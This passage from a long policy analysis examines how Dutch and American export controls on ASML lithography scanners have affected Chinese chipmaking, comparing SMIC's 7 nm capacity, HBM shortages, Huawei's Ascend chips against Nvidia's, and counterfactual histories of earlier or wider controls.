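But it has other customers, and Huawei's phone business is among the largest. Epoch AI says only that these phones ship in the tens of millions. If 40 million ship a year, their processors would take another 9,000 to 10,700 wafers a month. Phones and Ascends together would use 15,000 to 21,000 wafers a month, about as many as Nikkei reported China was making.

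Other designers would have to compete for what was left, and that seems to be happening. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. A queue of 15 companies is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' figure of 60,000 wafers a month for 2026, unless yields are far worse than the table assumes. It fits Nikkei's lower figure better. Memory and wafers can both be scarce, with Huawei short of HBM for its best chips while smaller companies wait for wafers.

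How much the memory shortage reduces China's chip output also depends on SMIC's disputed capacity. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. Making 5 million would take 26,000 to 58,000 wafers a month, depending on defect density and before packaging losses. SMIC could produce that many if SemiAnalysis' estimate of its capacity is right, but not if Nikkei's is.

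Patel, Kourabi and colleagues also cite the 2025 trade talks as evidence that memory limits China's output. China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. This suggests that HBM was what Beijing needed most at the time, though Beijing may also have asked for what it thought it could get.

### If memory is the limit, did the extra scanners matter?

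The extra scanners probably made little difference to AI chips up to the end of 2025, because TSMC could have supplied all the dies and foreign companies supplied nearly all the HBM. This seriously weakens the critics' case, since many of them care about the controls mainly because of AI.

Phone processors don't need HBM, so its supply doesn't limit their output. Ahmad and Wagner found ordinary phone memory from Samsung and CXMT in phones with the Kirin 9030. Huawei's phone processors, made in the tens of millions each year, take a large share of SMIC's 7 nm-class wafers, and more scanners let SMIC make more of these processors.

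Making phone chips also helped SMIC prepare to make AI chips. Shilov points out that the Kirin 9000S measures only about 107 mm², so it was a sensible chip for refining the process before SMIC attempted a 665 mm² Ascend die. Huawei could also move some of its wafers from phones to AI chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues note that Xiaomi and Oppo can still have TSMC make their phone chips, so China would not run out of phones if Huawei made fewer.

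Another reply to the objection, that a shortage of scanners could itself cause a shortage of memory, is not very convincing for HBM, although Chinese memory makers do use immersion scanners. CXMT processes about 250,000 wafers of memory a month and was using only about 2% of them for HBM at the end of 2025. According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, it had not yet installed the tools needed to convert ordinary memory lines to HBM. Those tools cut vertical connections through the dies and stack them, which scanners cannot do.

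The reply is more convincing for the Ascend 950PR. Epoch AI thinks the chip's slower memory probably comes from CXMT. If so, half of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 depend on ordinary memory lines. Those lines do need scanners, and CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, though it isn't known how many were for lithography.

The bottleneck is also likely to change. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to grow twentyfold, from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, but SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by less than 80% between the end of 2025 and 2027. If memory grows that much faster, SMIC's wafers will eventually become the scarcer part. Epoch AI says Huawei could stretch its HBM supply by pairing more computing power with each gigabyte, but this would take more silicon per chip and could move the bottleneck to SMIC sooner. Scanners that reached China in 2023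 and 2024 could then start to affect AI chip output several years after delivery.

Huawei's plans for 2027 suggest that it may expect memory to become easier to get. In 2026 it released the 950PR first and scheduled the 950DT, which needs HBM, for the last quarter. It has reversed the order for the next generation, with the 960DT due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips As it Targets* (2026).

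## How far the denial of EUV holds China back

Defenders of the Dutch rules argue that the refusal to sell EUV machines came in time and is what keeps China from making competitive advanced chips. The evidence supports most of this argument for manufacturing. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia is now adopting. The argument is weaker for AI computing, because memory and chip design account for more of China's shortfall than lithography does.

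### What EUV saves

The finest metal layer in SMIC's N+3 process has a pitch of 32.5 nm, or a half-pitch of about 16 nm. The Rayleigh formula gives the k1 that a scanner would need to print such lines in one exposure:

Immersion DUV: 16.25 / 143 = 0.11

EUV: 16.25 / 41 = 0.40

A single exposure cannot have a k1 below 0.25, so an immersion scanner cannot print the wires in one exposure, while an EUV scanner easily can. SMIC instead needs quadruple patterning, plus further exposures to cut the wires. One EUV mask can often carry the finished pattern, including the ends of the wires. The same scaling applies to vias. The 7 nm design from the Chinese Academy of Sciences needed four immersion masks for its vias because one exposure could not print holes less than 110 nm apart. At the same k1, EUV could print holes about 31 nm apart, and the design needs only 42 nm.

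Fewer exposures also mean less alignment error. If the scanner places an image slightly too far to the left, all the features on that mask shift together and the gaps between them stay the same. Features from two masks shift independently, so if each exposure can be off by 2.5 nm, the gap between two such features can be off by about 3.5 nm (2.5 × √2).

Each extra mask also means coating, exposing, developing and etching the wafer again, which lengthens production. This may partly explain why SMIC reportedly takes about twice as long as TSMC to make a 7 nm-class wafer, but it isn't the full explanation, because TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips without EUV.

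At the 7 nm level, EUV simplifies manufacturing more than it increases density. SMIC's N+3 is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, which uses EUV, but Ahmad and Wagner found that achieving this density makes SMIC's process more complex, less efficient and harder to control. These drawbacks grow with each finer process, because every layer whose pitch drops below 38 nm needs a second round of spacers.

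### The density gap with TSMC

Nvidia's newest generation of AI chips, Rubin, uses TSMC's N3P process, which has about twice the density of N+3. Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay near two to one through 2030, as TSMC moves to its A16 process by 2028 and A14 by 2029.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | EUV | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | About 93 | No | Kirin 9000S, 2023 |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | No | Kirin 9030, 2025 |
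| SMIC N+4 | 138 (projected) | No | Perhaps Ascend 970, 2028 |
| SMIC N+5 | 164 (projected) | No | – |
| TSMC N5 | About 138 | Yes | Kirin 9000, 2020 |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Yes | Nvidia Rubin, 2026 |

Losing access to EUV set back Huawei's phone processors. According to Ahmad and Wagner, Huawei was the only customer for N7+, TSMC's first EUV process, and one of the first two for N5, alongside Apple. American export controls ended that business in late 2020. Five years later, the best processor Huawei could get from SMIC was still about 18% less dense than the N5 process it had used in 2020.

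The same teardown report projects what SMIC could theoretically do at N+4 and N+5 without EUV. For N+4, SMIC would have to remove one of the five M0 wires that run between the power rails of each logic cell, which would help cut the cell's height from 228 to 198 nm. It would also have to halve the isolation gap between the two types of transistor, as Intel did on its Intel 4 process, and narrow the gate pitch from 57 to 54 nm. M2 would shrink from 40 to about 35 nm and need quadruple patterning. M1, at 36 nm, would also need it unless SMIC accepted a looser grid with less room for wiring. Up to three metal layers would then need quadruple patterning, compared with only M0 today.

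N+5 would require a bigger change, with SMIC moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. To do this, it would have to thin the wafer, align new contacts on the back with the transistors on the front, and build metal layers on the back. This would relax some of the pitches on the front, which would ease the lithography but add several difficult steps elsewhere in the process. The cell height would fall to 170 nm and the gate pitch to 53 nm.

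The projected densities come directly from these dimensions. For N+4, the calculation is 113.4 × (228/198) × (57/54) = 137.8. The projections therefore hold only if SMIC achieves every shrink and loses no density to looser layouts, and they don't include an estimate of yield. Ahmad and Wagner consider each step plausible but expect N+4 to be harder than N+3, take longer and leave less margin for error.

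If N+4 arrives in 2028, SMIC will match TSMC's N5 process eight years after TSMC introduced it. SMIC's N+2 process reached phones in 2023, five years after TSMC began making 7 nm chips. By this measure China is falling further behind, even though each of its processes is better than the last.

### From density to AI computing

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about a quadrillion operations a second (1 PFLOPS) in the 8-bit format that AI developers often use. That is roughly half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS, compared with 2 for the Ascend, according to Epoch AI.

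The H100 is a useful comparison because it contains almost the same amount of silicon, one die of 814 mm² against two of about 400 mm². TSMC makes it on a 5 nm-class process, which packs transistors about 1.2 times as densely as N+3. Density by itself therefore explains only a small part of the gap, leaving a factor of about 1.6 for clock speed, power and circuit design. Some of this remainder also comes from manufacturing, since Ahmad and Wagner point out that newer processes let a chip run faster at a given voltage.

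The B300 also comes from a 5 nm-class process, but its two dies are each close to the largest size a scanner can print, giving it about twice as much silicon as the Ascend. The differences in area and density together account for a factor of about 2.4. The remaining factor of 2.8 has other causes, including Nvidia's design of the circuits that do 4-bit arithmetic. Die size also depends partly on manufacturing limits, which is probably why Huawei shrank its dies for the Ascend 950.

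Huawei also makes fewer chips. Epoch AI converts each company's output into H100-equivalents, using the arithmetic speed of each chip on paper:

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 times |

By these figures, Huawei makes just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The gap in actual performance is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature.

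The denial of EUV can explain only part of that gap. If denser transistors doubled the speed of every chip Huawei makes this year, their total computing power would still be under 8% of Nvidia's. If Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia without making them any faster, the figure would be about 15%. The number of chips Huawei makes depends mostly on memory, which falls under a separate American rule, and on packaging and orders.

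As China makes more of its own HBM, the weakness of Huawei's chips should matter more relative to its shortage of memory. Epoch AI also models a scenario in which Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total advantage of nearly 200 times. By 2028 its advantage in memory would shrink to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte would grow to 9 times, for a total of about 100. The weakness of Huawei's chips would by then matter almost as much as the shortage of memory. The denial of EUV therefore probably limits China's AI computing less today than its defenders claim, and will limit it more later.

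Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia's lead per chip will reach about 17.5 times in 2027 looks too high. It depends on Rubin Ultra, which Epoch notes may have slipped to 2028 and lost some of its planned performance. Epoch's own model uses a value of 38 PFLOPS, which implies a lead of about 9.5 times over Huawei's next Ascend.

### Bigger packages and bigger clusters

Huawei can put more silicon into each chip without EUV. It plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, for a fourfold gain by the Ascend 970 in late 2028. The N+4 process should increase density by only about 20%, so the remaining 3.3-fold gain has to come from larger dies, more dies per package and better design.

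This can work, but larger dies lower the yield, and each failed package wastes more good silicon. Nvidia is doing the same from a better starting point. TSMC plans packages with 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die in 2026 and 14 times in 2028.

Huawei can also connect more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, links up to 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's current rack links 72. At the speeds given above, the SuperPoD has about 17 times the 4-bit computing speed of the Nvidia rack but uses 114 times as many chips. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, whereas traffic between distant chips in the SuperPoD passes through shared links that can become congested. The SuperPoD's performance therefore depends on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips.

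Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, which connect many chips to help with jobs too big for a few weak ones. But connecting chips doesn't increase the total number China has, so it doesn't change the 4% figure. These systems also depend on software that has already caused problems for users. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and returned to Nvidia.

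### Stacking logic on logic

Huawei's most ambitious substitute for EUV is LogicFolding, which splits a block of circuits between two dies and bonds them face to face. Thousands of tiny copper pads connect the dies, so signals can pass between them instead of travelling along long wires across the chip. Shorter wires need less power and allow higher clock speeds. For its first phone processor built this way, released in 2026, Huawei reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre, 41% less power and a 13% higher peak clock speed.

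The processor may be a cautious start, if Bùi is right that it mainly separates the cache from the computing circuits. AMD already stacks cache this way, which is easier than splitting the computing circuits themselves.

Huawei's density targets must be converted before they can be compared with TSMC's. Huawei aims for 292 million transistors per mm² in 2030 and 400 million in 2031. Ahmad and Wagner estimate the same targets at 215 and 295 million, using the measure they apply to other chipmakers. The two sets of figures differ by about as much as those for the unstacked Kirin 9030, so the cause is probably the same difference in counting. Even the lower figures include both layers of a stack. Counted that way, AMD's MI450X, a 2026 AI chip made with TSMC's processes, already has 460 million transistors per mm².

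Huawei does not plan to make a folded version of its Ascend AI chips before 2030. A phone processor uses perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend uses hundreds, so a stacked Ascend would be much harder to cool. Yield is also a problem. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of small phone dies work, but only 12% of 800 mm² dies do. If both dies in a stack have to work, about half of the phone stacks succeed, compared with 1–2% of the large ones. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difficulty, because a manufacturer can test dies and bond only the good ones, and Huawei can use dies smaller than 800 mm².

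Much of this route remains open because export controls don't cover most of the bonding and alignment tools, including those made by Besi, another Dutch company. According to Epoch AI, Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028 on TSMC's A16 process, which would give it nearly four times the density per footprint of an unfolded Ascend on N+4. LogicFolding also doesn't increase the number of transistors on a wafer. A chip with two layers needs twice the silicon, so stacking can improve each chip but doesn't increase the total output of SMIC's fabs.

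### Cheaper chips, and chips that are good enough

The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM, and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, which is half its advantage per chip, and the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth matters most when a model is generating text, because the chip must reread the model's data for each step.

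This is a reasonable objection to comparing single chips, but the Ascend's price is a guess, and Huawei would have to charge under $6,000 to match the B300's arithmetic per dollar. The price also may not reflect what the chip costs to make, especially if the state wants it made. And a good price is of limited use to customers who cannot get enough chips.

A stronger objection is that many uses do not need the best chips. Ahmad and Wagner argue that Chinese chips can matter strategically without matching TSMC's if they are good enough for phones, inference (running a finished AI model), networking and security-sensitive work. The Kirin 9030 already runs Huawei's flagship phones. A military buyer may care more about having a supply that no foreign government can cut off than about speed.

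China can make 7 nm-class chips without EUV, and how much this weakens the case for denying it EUV depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep China behind the frontier, these chips don't weaken the case, because they are behind it. If the aim is to deny China's armed forces useful computing, withholding EUV falls well short, because a 7 nm-class chip can do a great deal. Training the largest AI models falls somewhere between these cases, since Chinese laboratories can use weaker chips for it but need very many of them, and they still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

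### China's own EUV machine

The cap lasts only as long as China has no EUV machines of its own. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. A team that included former ASML engineers had finished it in early 2025. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Its main weakness was the optics, because the researchers had struggled to obtain mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

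The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that the machine had still not exposed a wafer as of August 2026. The article also reports that one Chinese group's light source, which turns molten tin into a glowing plasma, has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines. Another group converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%.

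In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source. It said that 90% of the parts were Chinese and that it could sell the source within three to five years. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the source produces only 15 watts. Exposure time is inversely proportional to power, so with otherwise equal equipment each exposure would take 40 times as long as with ASML's source.

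Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, who specialises in EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China's announcements of EUV progress may be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions are pointless. Ahn recalled that an earlier Chinese DUV machine also drew attention but, as far as Ahn knew, had not gone into mass production.

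These dates conflict less than they appear to, because making a first working chip is much easier than building a machine that a fab can rely on. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019. China should need less time because it knows the technology works and it can study parts of existing machines. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who once worked at ASML, told Reuters that the project was technically feasible and only the timeline was in doubt. Even if the prototype makes a chip in 2028, Chinese fabs are unlikely to have EUV in volume before the 2030s.

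The project is some evidence that the denial of EUV holds China back. China offered returning specialists signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, which it would be unlikely to do if multi-patterning met its needs. People familiar with the project also told Reuters that export restrictions had held back Huawei's production of advanced chips. But one of them said the broader aim was to remove the United States from China's supply chains entirely, which China might have pursued even if ASML had been free to sell EUV machines to China.

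### The suspected ASML machine

A smuggled EUV machine would let China get around the cap sooner than building its own. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's senior executives that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any part specially designed for one (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). US officials spoke of exports of EUV-related equipment, which ASML also denies, but declined to provide evidence, citing the sensitivity of the information.

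An internal ASML presentation that Bloomberg obtained supports the company's denial. It lists 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired ones, none of them in China, Tom's Hardware reports. Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so a fab could hardly run one without ASML noticing. In early December 2026 Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, repeated that the company knew where every machine was and how it was running, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). The American government has still published no evidence for its suspicion.

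A complete working machine in China therefore looks very unlikely. However, Reuters reported that the Shenzhen project salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates there are working out how to copy components of both EUV and DUV machines. The report and ASML's denial can both be true, because the denial covers only what ASML itself shipped. Such parts would be more useful to China's engineers for learning than to SMIC for making chips.

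### Why the EUV cap is no defence of the immersion rules

The cap has held for more than seven years, in large part because the decision came before any machine had arrived. Engineers in China had none to operate, copy or maintain. But refusing the machines was not enough by itself, because Huawei could still buy chips that TSMC had made with EUV until the United States stopped that trade in 2020.

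Neither step is evidence about the immersion rules of 2023 and 2024. If the Dutch government had never required a licence for any immersion scanner, or had started requiring one in October 2022, China would still have no EUV machine and defenders could still point to TSMC's lead. The cap therefore shows that the refusal of 2019 succeeded, but not whether the later rules came in time.

If anything, the lack of EUV makes the timing of the immersion rules more important. SMIC replaces one EUV exposure with several immersion exposures, and Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more silicon. Huawei needs nearly seven Ascend 950s to match the arithmetic of one B300, and together they contain more than three times as much logic silicon. Every additional wafer takes up time on immersion scanners, which China was still free to buy for most of the licensing gap.

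## What earlier or wider Dutch controls would have changed

To judge what the delay cost, one has to compare what China can make today with what it could have made under different rules. Consider three alternative histories, each starting on 7 October 2022:

- History A: the Dutch rule of September 2023 arrives at once, with the same scope.
- History B: the rule also covers the NXT:1980i, for every buyer in China.
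- History C: the rule also stops ASML from servicing immersion scanners in China.

In all three histories, Dutch officials refuse every licence for a Chinese buyer, which is stricter than their actual policy. The starting point is China's actual 7 nm-class capacity in 2026, which is about 20,000 wafers a month according to Nikkei's sources and about 60,000 according to Patel and colleagues. At 1,700 wafers a month per scanner, that capacity requires 12 or 36 scanners. The results are rough, but the differences between the histories are large.

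### The same rule eleven months earlier

The Dutch order of June 2023, published in the Staatscourant (the government gazette) as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), covers DUV machines that can print features of 45 nm or less with an overlay of 1.50 nm or better on a single machine. It does not name any scanner model, but the overlay limit includes the NXT:2000i, at 1.4 nm, and excludes the NXT:1980Di, at 1.6 nm.

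History A would have kept out the roughly 25 newer scanners that China received before 2024. But the buyers could have ordered the NXT:1980i instead, which needed no licence from any government until November 2023. Something close to this happened in 2024, when the newer models were no longer available and Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled. Buyers lose little capacity by switching, because the latest version of the NXT:1980i prints more wafers an hour than the NXT:2000i or NXT:2050i.

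Some replacements might have come too late, because ASML had a long backlog and, after 17 November 2023, a scanner bound for one of SMIC's advanced fabs needed an American licence. If half of the scanners on China's 7 nm-class lines are newer models bought during the gap, and SMIC could have replaced only four in five of them, capacity in 2026 would be 10% lower, a loss of 2,000 or 6,000 wafers a month depending on the starting point.

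History A might have done more damage to quality. The newer scanners' better overlay probably helped SMIC most with N+3. Without those scanners, N+3 might have come later or yielded fewer good chips. This is uncertain because ASML had been selling the NXT:2000i since 2018, and SMIC may already have owned some.

### A rule that covered the NXT:1980i

The Dutch government extended its export licensing to the NXT:1980i in September 2024, mainly by raising the overlay limit. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) adds a category for scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. If the limit had been 2.40 nm from October 2022 and officials had refused all licences, China would have received about 230 fewer immersion scanners by the end of 2025.

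No other ASML model could have replaced them. Nikon also makes immersion scanners, so History B works only if Japan adopts a similar rule. Chinese fabs could have looked for second-hand machines or used dry scanners for more layers, at an extra cost that SemiAnalysis thought state subsidies could easily cover. But the best substitute would have been the immersion scanners that Chinese companies already owned.

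Most of the 230 scanners were not needed for 7 nm-class chips. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 or so machines China bought in 2024 could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafers. At 1,700 wafers a month each, they could process about 1.8 million a year, or 150,000 a month, which is two and a half times the higher estimate of China's capacity in 2026. History B would therefore have mainly affected memory and older logic chips, such as those made at 28 nm. It would have reduced 7 nm-class output only to the extent that existing scanners could not make up the difference.

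The assumption that officials would refuse every licence also matters a great deal. When the Dutch government extended its rule in 2024, it expected nine licence applications at first and five a year after that. ASML sold perhaps 80 immersion scanners to China in 2025, so one licence can evidently cover several machines. If officials had applied a wider rule that leniently from October 2022, it would have stopped few sales except those to advanced fabs.

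*Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that ASML expected the new American rule to affect equipment worth 10–15% of its annual shipments to China. If the same share applied to the 60 or so immersion scanners that China received between October 2022 and the end of 2023, roughly six to nine went to advanced fabs. Those scanners could support 10,000 to 15,000 wafers a month, a large number compared with Nikkei's figure. But a rule limited to those fabs would have left SMIC free to buy the same scanners for its other buildings.

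### The scanners SMIC already owned

SemiAnalysis counted "over a hundred DUV tools" at SMIC alone in January 2023. It argued that SMIC could switch them to 7 nm production and make well over 100,000 wafers a month, and that its 7 nm capacity could far exceed TSMC's if it also took over other Chinese chipmakers' DUV machines. Only about five immersion scanners had reached China in the last months of 2022, so nearly all of SMIC's machines must have predated the licensing gap. If SemiAnalysis was right, even History B came too late.

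But the count includes dry machines. About a third of the DUV machines ASML sold in 2024 were immersion scanners, and if SMIC's machines had the same mix, it would have about 35 immersion scanners. This fits the "well over 30" advanced immersion scanners that Patel and colleagues had heard about by September 2023, though some of those arrived during the gap. A reasonable range for October 2022 is 20 to 35 immersion scanners.

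If each scanner processes 1,700 wafers a month, 35 scanners can support about 60,000 wafers a month. To exceed 100,000, all 35 would have to run nonstop on 7 nm wafers, with no more than 40 immersion exposures per wafer. SMIC would also have to give up its other immersion work and find enough etching and deposition tools to match. The SemiAnalysis figure is therefore closer to a physical limit than to a forecast.

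The old fleet still weakens History B considerably. If SMIC had moved half of its immersion scanners to 7 nm-class work, it could have made 17,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. Moving all of them would have raised that to 34,000 to 60,000, but SMIC would have lost its customers for older chips.

How much B changes by 2026 therefore depends on which estimate of China's real capacity is right. If China has 60,000 wafers a month, B would probably have cut that by half or more. If it has 20,000, SMIC could have reached nearly the same level with half of its old fleet. In that case, B would mostly have limited later expansion, because China's reported target of 100,000 wafers a month needs about 60 scanners, far more than SMIC had in 2022.

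Even in History B, SMIC could probably have made the dies for the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects this year. Those dies require about 5,500 to 10,700 wafers a month, so most of the lost output would have been chips for Huawei's phones. History B would have reduced China's ability to expand AI chip production more than it would have reduced AI chip output so far.

### Stopping service as well

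History C would have directly restricted support for the scanners already in China. This would have needed little additional law, because the Dutch orders cover specially designed parts, software and technology as well as whole scanners. Officials could have refused licences to export the parts, software and technology. ASML's staff in China might still have been legally allowed to do hands-on work with parts already there.

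Estimates of how much losing service would hurt Chinese fabs vary widely. Fedasiuk and Torres put the interval between specialized maintenance visits at about six months. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, thought existing fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months" if the United States cut off both sales and service for nearly all foreign chipmaking equipment, which would do more damage than losing service for scanners alone. A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had expected China to be able to service the restricted machines itself within two years.

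The table is based on the assumptions that the old scanners do between a quarter and three quarters of their normal work after more than three years without ASML's help, and that SMIC moves half of its old immersion fleet to 7 nm-class production.

| 7 nm-class capacity in 2026, wafers a month | If real capacity is 20,000 | If real capacity is 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| History A | 18,000–20,000 | 54,000–60,000 |
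| History B | 17,000–20,000 | 17,000–30,000 |
| History C | 4,000–15,000 | 4,000–22,000 |

The range for C is mostly a guess about Chinese repair skills. But C is the only scenario in which SMIC might have struggled to make the Ascend dies even if it had given them priority. C would also have had a drawback for the governments imposing it. According to Domino Theory, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warned that if the company stopped servicing its machines in China, it would no longer know where they were or what they were making.

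### How scanners and wafers move between fabs

The stricter histories include a rule for the whole of China because a rule for particular fabs is easy to get round. The simplest way is to move wafers to a scanner in an unrestricted fab. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala describe two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track. One building makes advanced logic and is on the US Entity List, which lists companies that need a licence to buy American goods. The other officially runs only older processes and could import most equipment freely. An advanced wafer could cross the bridge for a few processing steps and then return.

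Huawei's partners seem to have copied the arrangement. PXW, a listed company building an advanced logic fab, is across the street from Pengjin, which was not listed and said it made a different kind of chip. A company can also take delivery of a machine at a warehouse and later install it elsewhere, or buy equipment for a 28 nm line and then change what the line makes.

The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because satellite photographs and company records identify the neighbours without showing wafers or scanners crossing between them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee, still cited the bridge in a letter to the US commerce secretary, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China*. He complained that the American rules still applied fab by fab.

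The Dutch government considered one part of the problem early on: whether Dutch machines could reach China through intermediaries. Asked about this in *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (Eppink and Schreinemacher, 2023), Liesje Schreinemacher, then trade minister, replied that buyers could not simply install such a machine somewhere else. She said the machine is large and complex, the site has to meet technical requirements, and staff from the Netherlands always help set it up, for which they need export licences.

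This answer addresses the risk that someone resells a scanner well, but it doesn't address a bridge between two fabs or a fab that changes its product after the engineers have left. When Schreinemacher gave it in April 2023, the NXT:1980i did not need a Dutch licence anyway.

End-user rules also depend on names and definitions that a company can change. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT's DRAM fell under the American limits of 2022 but escaped them in 2023, when BIS changed how it measured the memory cells. The company also renamed its process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. To enforce such rules, the House Select Committee on the CCP wants toolmakers to inspect fabs regularly and fit location trackers to their machines. A country-wide rule needs much less checking inside China, but it also blocks the many buyers who make only ordinary chips.

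### Washington's share of the delay

The United States also moved slowly. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, almost two years before it imposed rules on China as a whole. But it presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, and decided all other applications case by case. The exception was wide because, as Patel and colleagues point out, most etching, deposition and inspection tools for 7 nm can plausibly serve a 28 nm line too.

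Many applications then succeeded. One toolmaker won approval for 110 of its 196 applications to supply SMIC. A second filed 66 between January 2021 and September 2024, of which BIS approved 39, denied five and returned 13 without a decision, while nine were still pending. Across the two companies, officials approved 149 applications and denied 27, an approval rate of about 85% among those decided.

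These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the approved items were probably not advanced equipment and some of the applications may date from before October 2022. But they show that a Chinese company on an American blacklist could still buy a lot of American equipment. BIS did not move several SMIC companies to a presumption of denial until December 2024, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*.

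A Dutch MP also complained about American sales of etching and deposition tools, which SMIC was reportedly ordering for 28 nm lines and using for 7 nm. In parliamentary questions in September 2024, Laurens Dassen of the Volt party said that China could make advanced chips on older ASML scanners only with American etching technology, and that Washington restricted that technology in October 2022 only after Dutch companies had asked for equal treatment (Dassen and Klever 2024, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*). Reinette Klever, the trade minister by then, declined to discuss talks with other governments.

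American companies' factories abroad were another gap. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Lam Research could not ship an etching chamber from the United States to an advanced Chinese fab, but could legally sell the same chamber from its factory in Malaysia if no American took part. BIS extended its rules to equipment made in Malaysia and several other countries that December.

The American rules reduced US toolmakers' sales to companies already on a list. Combined sales to these companies by Applied Materials, KLA and Lam fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, while combined sales to them by ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. But Lam's sales to Chinese companies that were on a list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, mostly because of sales to customers that the US government had not yet listed. American toolmakers were under tighter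 rules than ASML, but those rules had much the same gaps.

### The American rule that could have covered ASML

The United States could have tried to impose something like History B by itself through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. A version that BIS issued in December 2024 covers foreign chipmaking equipment containing any integrated circuit made with American technology or software. Almost every complex machine contains such a circuit, but BIS exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

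The exemption was a choice, since BIS had already used its 2023 zero-content rule to control shipments of the NXT:1980i to advanced fabs. Domino Theory attributes that step to the foreign direct product rule, which is a separate legal tool. BIS could in principle have applied either one to ASML in October 2022. Fedasiuk and Torres point out that the light sources in ASML's scanners come from Cymer, a California company that ASML owns.

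American officials had reasons for preferring to negotiate. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala favour a zero-content rule and think it could stop Chinese expansion at once, but they expect it to offend the Dutch government, provoke severe Chinese retaliation and give foreign toolmakers more reason to remove American parts from their machines. Fedasiuk and Torres would use the power only if diplomacy fails.

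Threatening to use the rule was useful even without applying it. According to Domino Theory, several reports in the summer of 2024 said that Washington might use the rule to make the Dutch government control servicing, though Domino Theory doubts that the law allowed this. Dutch officials extended their own rule in September and confirmed soon afterwards that it covered spare parts and software updates. Medill on the Hill reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations urged lawmakers at a congressional hearing in November 2025 to end the exemption for the 33 countries.

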